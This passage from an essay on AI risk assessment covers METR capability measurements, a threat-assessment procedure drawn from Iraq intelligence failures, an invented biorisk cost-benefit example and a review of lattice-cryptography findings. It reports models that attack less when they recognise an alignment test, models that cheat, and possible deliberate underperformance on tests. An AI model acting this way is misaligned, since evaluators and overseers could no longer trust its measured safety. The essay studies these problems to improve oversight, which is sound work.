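If its successor recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent. The successor looks eight times safer, although it behaves no better when it does not recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot rule out a similar effect in the newer Claude models, which attacked far less than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to identify the exercise as an alignment test.

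Evaluators can check a model's reasoning as well as its score. METR reports in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that it used an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught the model cheating many times. This method depends on models writing down what they are doing, and a model that convinces itself that its victim is simulated could mislead the reviewer too.

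### AI that does AI research

Developers also watch for models that can speed up AI research, because such models could make every other danger arrive sooner. The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers a computer can check. At that rate, a six-month-old assessment understates the horizon by a factor of about three.

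Evaluators have struggled to keep their tests hard enough for the newest models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that these models could not do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI capabilities, and some now worry about this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a forecast made early in 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecast was 24. That soon seemed too low, but it now looks rather good against the November figure of 27 hours, although the comparison is rough because that figure came from different tasks.

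People can easily read too much into these figures. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it cannot be trusted to do important work of that length unsupervised. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the professional workforce. Software tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest work to train models to do.

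Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models did poorly on METR's less tidy tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. For now, people who rely on old assessments are likely to miss how good AI has become at programming. Extending the chart to all research, however, is likely to overstate how close AI is to replacing researchers.

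Safety depends on how much these abilities speed up real AI development, which outsiders find hard to check. Newsroom America reports a METR finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing that evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen it were unsure what it meant.

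## How can an AI assessment consider more threats without overstating them?

People who assess AI can search widely for dangers without exaggerating them if they treat imagining a threat, judging how likely it is, and deciding what to do about it as separate tasks. The procedure below puts those tasks in order. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

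| Step | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List threats freely, without probabilities | Missing a threat that nobody wrote down | Good: in experiments, people neglect what a list leaves out |
| 2. Have other people estimate them | Threats seeming likelier once imagined | Good for the problem, weak for this cure |
| 3. Say what would count for and against each | Reading missing evidence as proof of danger | Case histories, mainly Iraq; the best-known method did not improve accuracy |
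| 4. Carry uncertainty through every step | Layering | Arithmetic, so only as good as the estimates |
| 5. Report the likeliest and worst cases separately | Mistaking a worst case for a forecast | Case histories |
| 6. Match the cost and reversibility of safeguards to the probability | Treating a small chance as a certainty | Arithmetic, with uncertain costs and losses |
| 7. Set a review date, withdraw discredited evidence, score both kinds of error | Old mistakes surviving, and overcorrection | Fairly good for scoring, case histories for the rest |

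### Listing and estimating

The people making the list should write each entry as a threat model, an explicit account of who or what could cause the harm and by what steps. An entry only has to be possible. If they also have to estimate probabilities in the same meeting, some people will keep their odder ideas to themselves, and the ideas they do describe will seem more likely than they are.

Other people should then make the estimates, working separately before they compare answers. One survey offers some evidence on whom to choose. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial of novices described earlier, in which about 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks. The median forecast was 40 per cent among virologists and 16 per cent among superforecasters,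 people with a record of accurate forecasts. Only 17 virologists took part, and the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. Still, knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good estimates, and virologists may be more useful for writing the list.

Separate estimates help less if the estimators have all read the same material. The WMD Commission thought Western intelligence services agreed about Iraq partly because they had shared so many reports, and even analysis, without saying who the sources were. Several services could repeat one informant and seem to confirm each other. Similarly, three AI developers might cite the same virology test, and estimators need to know that it is only one piece of evidence.

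### What would count for and against a threat

Before looking at the evidence, estimators should write down what they expect to see if the threat is real and what they expect to see if it isn't. American analysts didn't do this with Iraq. Between June 2000 and January 2003, specialised technical sensors produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraqi weapons, and none gave a definitive sign of weapons activity. The WMD Commission found that these reports had little influence, partly because analysts discounted information that didn't fit and partly because few of them understood this kind of intelligence. A sensor can easily miss a hidden laboratory, so perhaps the reports deserved little weight. But if analysts had worked out beforehand how often the sensors would detect a real programme, they would have known how much the lack of a definitive sign counted against there being one.

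Officials also passed up a simple test of Curveball. In the spring of 2003, searchers in Iraq found trailers that resembled the mobile factories he had described. CIA officers suggested showing him photographs of the trailers mixed with photographs of other things, which would have been useful because he could have failed to pick out the trailers. Military collectors and the CIA's own weapons analysts thought the test unnecessary, and apparently nobody ran it.

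Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose something similar for AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They argue that anyone who uses test results to call a model safe is making at least three assumptions:

- The testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
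- The testers got the model to show its full ability.

They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, with outside experts checking the justifications. They think developers may be able to justify some of them when the concern is a human misusing the model. They see no way yet to justify them for an AI acting on its own, which might find a route no human had considered or deliberately do badly on a test.

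This is a good proposal, but it covers only mistakes that make a dangerous model look safe. Someone who calls a model dangerous also assumes that a model which passes the test could help with the real task, that it didn't cheat, and that its users couldn't have got the same help elsewhere. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes two early studies, only one of which tested the last assumption. In the first, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. There was no internet-only group for comparison, so the study couldn't show how much the chatbots had added. In the second, researchers at RAND randomly assigned 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. A developer should have to list the assumptions behind an alarming claim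 as well as those behind a reassuring one.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. They also say that many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so the rule could stop a lot of work as soon as it took effect. That might be right if the possible losses are large enough, but its supporters should then argue openly about those losses. Publishing the assumptions is worthwhile whether or not the rule is right.

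Sometimes the evidence cannot settle the question. In the *Analysis* chapter of its report, the WMD Commission called analysts' failure to admit this by far the most damaging weakness it had seen in their methods. AI testers need to be free to report that a test was inconclusive.

### Teams that argue the other side

A challenge team, often called a red team, disputes the main assessment. The WMD Commission encouraged the intelligence agencies to create such teams and said they "must be licensed to be troublesome". It also insisted that they take contrarian positions, "not just ones that take a harder line", a flaw it saw in Team B. In a footnote, the commission praised Team B for bringing in outside expertise, but said it was a mistake not to have also created a "Team C" to argue that the Soviet Union might be weaker than either the agencies or Team B believed.

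A Team C would have been useful in 1976. It could have argued, correctly, that the Backfire was a bomber for Europe and Asia and that the growth of Soviet military spending had slowed. But a team that argued in 1964 for even lower missile forecasts would have been badly wrong. Opposing teams show readers the range of conclusions the evidence can support, but the truth may not be halfway between them.

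One team could argue that the draft assessment of an AI model understates the danger, and another that it overstates it. In 2025 the first team could reasonably have pointed to the virology scores, and the second could reasonably have predicted that novices would struggle in a laboratory.

The commission warned that such teams are "at best, an incomplete solution". Analysts have to test alternatives each time they weigh a piece of evidence, because a team that arrives at the end may not notice what the analysts misread months earlier. Analysts also need to share the alternatives they consider with policymakers. The former head of State Department intelligence recalled that people had considered whether Saddam might have disarmed, but rejected the idea because they thought he would then have had no reason to hide it. No agency published a paper on the possibility, so policymakers could not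 judge that reasoning for themselves.

*Analysis* advises against leaving dissent to a permanent office. Such an office could lose credibility and develop its own biases, and everyone else might stop criticising because they thought it was somebody else's job. The commission preferred to assign the role of dissenter case by case. But a person told to disagree may not mean it, and sincere dissenters seem to stimulate more original ideas, so a manager should look first for someone who already disagrees. The chapter also says that the CIA's Red Cell, a permanent office, was especially valuable on Libya, but the details are classified.

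Other evidence on challenge teams is discouraging. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* calls the Pentagon's record with them "mixed at best". Mitchell's *Team B Intelligence Coups* treats Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission as precedents for the run-up to the Iraq war, when unofficial groups sent misleading assessments straight to policymakers. "Coup" is a strong word for the Rumsfeld Commission, which Congress set up and whose members agreed unanimously. But his argument supports requiring that a challenge team's paper reach readers together with the paper it disputes.

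### An invented case of biological misuse

This example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A developer is about to release a model and fears that somebody will use it in a biological attack that causes $10 billion of damage. Its estimators describe one way this could happen within a year:

1. Somebody who wants to carry out such an attack asks the model for help: 0.8.
2. The model gives them important help that they could not have got elsewhere: 0.4.
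3. They succeed in the practical work: 0.3.
4. The attack causes damage on the scale the developer fears: 0.1.

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0096,

or about 1 per cent.

The total will be too low if the estimator forgets that the chance given to each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A random person might have almost no chance of managing the practical work, but someone who is determined and has already got useful help would have a better one. A step belongs in the chain only if its failure would stop the attack, and adding unnecessary steps also makes the total too low. If a sceptic adds four unnecessary steps and gives each a chance of 0.8, the total falls from 0.96 to 0.39 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new.

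The developer should report to its managers both the most likely outcome, that nobody carries out such an attack with the model's help this year, and the worst case examined, an attack costing $10 billion, which has about a 1 per cent chance of happening. It should label the worst case at the start, as the CIA did in its paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda, because readers easily miss a late warning. The WMD Commission noted that, in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, the agencies said twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and admitted only on page 13 that they knew even less about the programme than they had before the Gulf War.

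The estimators are least sure about the last step, whose probability they think could be between 0.05 and 0.3. Across that range, the total varies from 0.48 to 2.88 per cent.

The estimators also need an allowance for routes they haven't listed. Suppose that a third of the developer's past safety incidents happened in ways that nobody had written down. The listed route might then account for only two thirds of the danger, so they add half of the original 1 per cent, or 0.5 percentage points. This method is crude, but adding nothing would imply that the list was complete.

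The developer can choose between two safeguards. A better filter on the model's answers costs $10 million and would avert 30 per cent of the expected loss. Delaying the release to build stronger protections costs $200 million and would avert 80 per cent. The table shows the loss each safeguard would avert, minus its cost.

| Chance of the last step | Total chance, with the allowance | Net benefit of the filter | Net benefit of the delay |
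|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98% | $19 million | −$122 million |
| 0.1 | 1.46% | $34 million | −$83 million |
| 0.3 | 3.38% | $91 million | $70 million |

The filter is the better choice in every row, though in the last row the delay is also better than doing nothing. The delay becomes better than the filter only if the total chance exceeds 3.8 per cent, which would require the last step to have a chance of about 0.34. The managers therefore don't need to settle whether the last step's chance is 0.05 or 0.3. An official who treated the attack as certain would see a benefit of about $3 billion from the filter and $7.8 billion from the delay, and would choose the delay.

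The answer can change if the developer plans to let anyone download the model, because users can then remove the filter and the developer cannot take the model back. The choice is then between the delay and no safeguard, and at 3.38 per cent the delay is worth $70 million. At 1.46 per cent the delay still costs more than it saves, but these figures leave out the value of being able to change the decision later. They also assume that each safeguard works equally well against listed and unlisted routes. That assumption favours the filter, because its designers can't train it to block a route they haven't thought of.

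*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, attempts a calculation of this kind. It uses tests of AI's abilities to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. It gives low, middle and high figures (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) alongside estimates from six subject experts and five superforecasters. Readers can see how far these people disagree, which a single number would hide.

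### Forecasting epidemics with and without AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that follows several of these steps. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI gained certain abilities or if governments and companies added safeguards.

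| What the experts had to assume | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, companies would keep their leading models closed and make them hard to trick into giving forbidden answers, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that reduction would save an average of 850 lives a year, which a government could compare with the cost of the safeguards.

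The institute gave all these figures together, which made it clear which ones depended on an assumption. Even so, there is some reason to doubt the 1.5 per cent figure. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team on the virology test by April 2025. If the experts meant their answers literally, forecasts made after that should have been close to 1.5 per cent. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group about a similar outbreak, the median was again 0.3 per cent.

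The two groups may simply have disagreed, and the questions weren't identical. Imagining a striking new ability may also have made an epidemic seem likelier than it did once the ability had arrived and life had gone on as before. A researcher could find out by asking the same people before and after such an ability arrives.

The follow-up survey also shows how to decide in advance what would count as evidence. Before the forecasters knew the result of the laboratory trial, the researchers asked them how different results would change their estimates of the risk. Of the 65 people who answered again afterwards, 26 had lowered their estimate, 30 had kept it the same and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small change seems right, because the trial tested only one part of the route to an epidemic. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a later trial found that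 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. In that case, their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent.

### Saying what was not broken

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the encryption in use today. Cryptographers have designed "post-quantum" replacements, many of which rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, published its view the same day.

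CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) separates what the attack broke from what it did not. The attack works on certain "structured" lattices, and it means that scaling up some systems would add much less security than experts had believed. But it doesn't break the two American standards that use structured lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It needs vastly more computation to attack them than older methods, which were already far beyond reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The attack gains its advantage as each component of a system grows, but the standards scale up by adding more components of a fixed size. Anthropic also reported no better attack on "unstructured" lattices, and none that used ordinary computers.

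The panel also expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and said that nobody yet knew whether the improvements would threaten the standards. It told organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the strongest setting each application can support, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and build systems in which they can quickly replace a broken scheme. This advice suited the uncertainty, because most of the measures are fairly cheap and help whether or not the attack improves. A more alarming statement might have led people to delay the move and keep older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. Some press coverage was equally careful. The headline of Otto (2026), *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, continues "not a reason to worry".

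The assessment has two weaknesses. CIRG gave no probability or date for the improvements it expected, so nobody can score that forecast. It also had to rely on Anthropic's word that the search for other attacks had found none. As with the Soviet submarine detector, a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something that was there. The panel seems to have recognised this, because it asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

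Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. Anyone who had taken the panel's statement as reassurance about all encryption would have been wrong, but the panel had given no such reassurance about the older systems. The findings strengthened the case for its advice to keep moving to new ones. Both companies said they would move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

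### Reviewing, withdrawing and scoring

Every assessment needs a review deadline, which should depend on how fast the subject changes. At the pace METR measured, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year. Annual reviews would be far too infrequent for software, though they might be enough for a danger that changes more slowly. A new trial or a serious incident should also trigger a review.

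The reviewers should withdraw evidence that has turned out to be false. Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations used information from a source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared a fabricator. According to the WMD Commission, an official from the service that had distributed the source's report attended meetings to check the speech but did not realise that the information came from him. *Analysis* recommends an electronic flag on every discredited report and every paper that cites it, and notes that legal databases have had such systems for decades. AI assessors could flag test results in the same way when they find that a model cheated, or that a tester who reported a reassuring score had not got the model to show its full ability.

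Scoring is harder because the worst dangers are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives an epidemic a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 3 per cent. If no epidemic happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Such a small difference is almost no evidence of who was right, and it could take decades to find out. Forecasts of things that happen sooner, such as test results, success rates in laboratory trials and the number of security incidents, are more useful to score.

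Forecasts about AI and biology were too low for test scores and too high for laboratory work, which shows why assessors should record both kinds of error. An organisation that recorded only the forecasts that were too low would conclude that it should worry more about everything. One that recorded both would expect test scores to rise faster and would be more cautious about what those scores mean in practice. It will soon have more forecasts to check, since the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

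### Do the numbers give false precision?

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as 0.96 per cent suggests knowledge that nobody has. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was 0.3 per cent, which doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, so even quite typical forecasters could differ by a factor of 200.

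Using words instead of a number would hide it even better. "We cannot rule it out" is true whether the probability is 0.005, 1 or 30 per cent, so it doesn't help a manager choose which safeguards to buy. The remedy is to round the figure, give the range, and explain where each part came from. The choice then depends on whether the range includes a decision threshold. The filter in the invented case is worth buying at any probability above 0.33 per cent. If the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, reasonable people would disagree about whether to buy it, and it would make sense to pay for better evidence.

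The objection is much stronger when people repeat a number without the reasons for it, as they did with the figure of 500 tons of Iraqi chemical agent. If the estimators can't explain a number, they should leave it out and say they don't know.

### Could the evidence arrive too late?

The more serious objection is that a dangerous ability might appear before anyone has evidence of it. Developers often test for weaker "precursor" abilities and plan to act when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the precursors appear well before the dangerous ability. The two could appear together, or a model could gain both between one test and the next.

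Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about the delay. In their mathematical model, testers take the highest level of danger that any test detects as their estimate of how dangerous an AI is. Suppose that danger rises steadily and that the tests are equally sensitive at every level. The chance that the tests still haven't shown that an AI is over a threshold, *m* months after it crossed, is then

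e^(−*rm*),

where *r* measures how sensitive the tests are. If *r* is one third, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody has noticed after three months, and a 14 per cent chance after six. The average delay is three months. To shorten it, Bova and colleagues advise testers to divide their effort between abilities close to what AI can do now and more dangerous ones. Their model assumes that a test never credits an AI with more than it can do, so it can show misses but not false alarms. Real tests produce both, because models sometimes cheat.

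The procedure already allows a developer to add a filter without waiting for proof, even when the chance of an attack is below 1 per cent. The developer can also set its trigger early enough to allow for delays in testing and in installing safeguards. If tests run three months behind and a safeguard takes two months to install, the developer should act when a model is about five months of progress below the dangerous level.

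An early trigger has a downside, since progress may slow down and the danger may arrive much later or not at all. If the trigger only adds a filter, the developer would lose a little money and annoy some customers. It would lose far more by halting development, so it should want stronger evidence before setting the trigger for a halt five months early.
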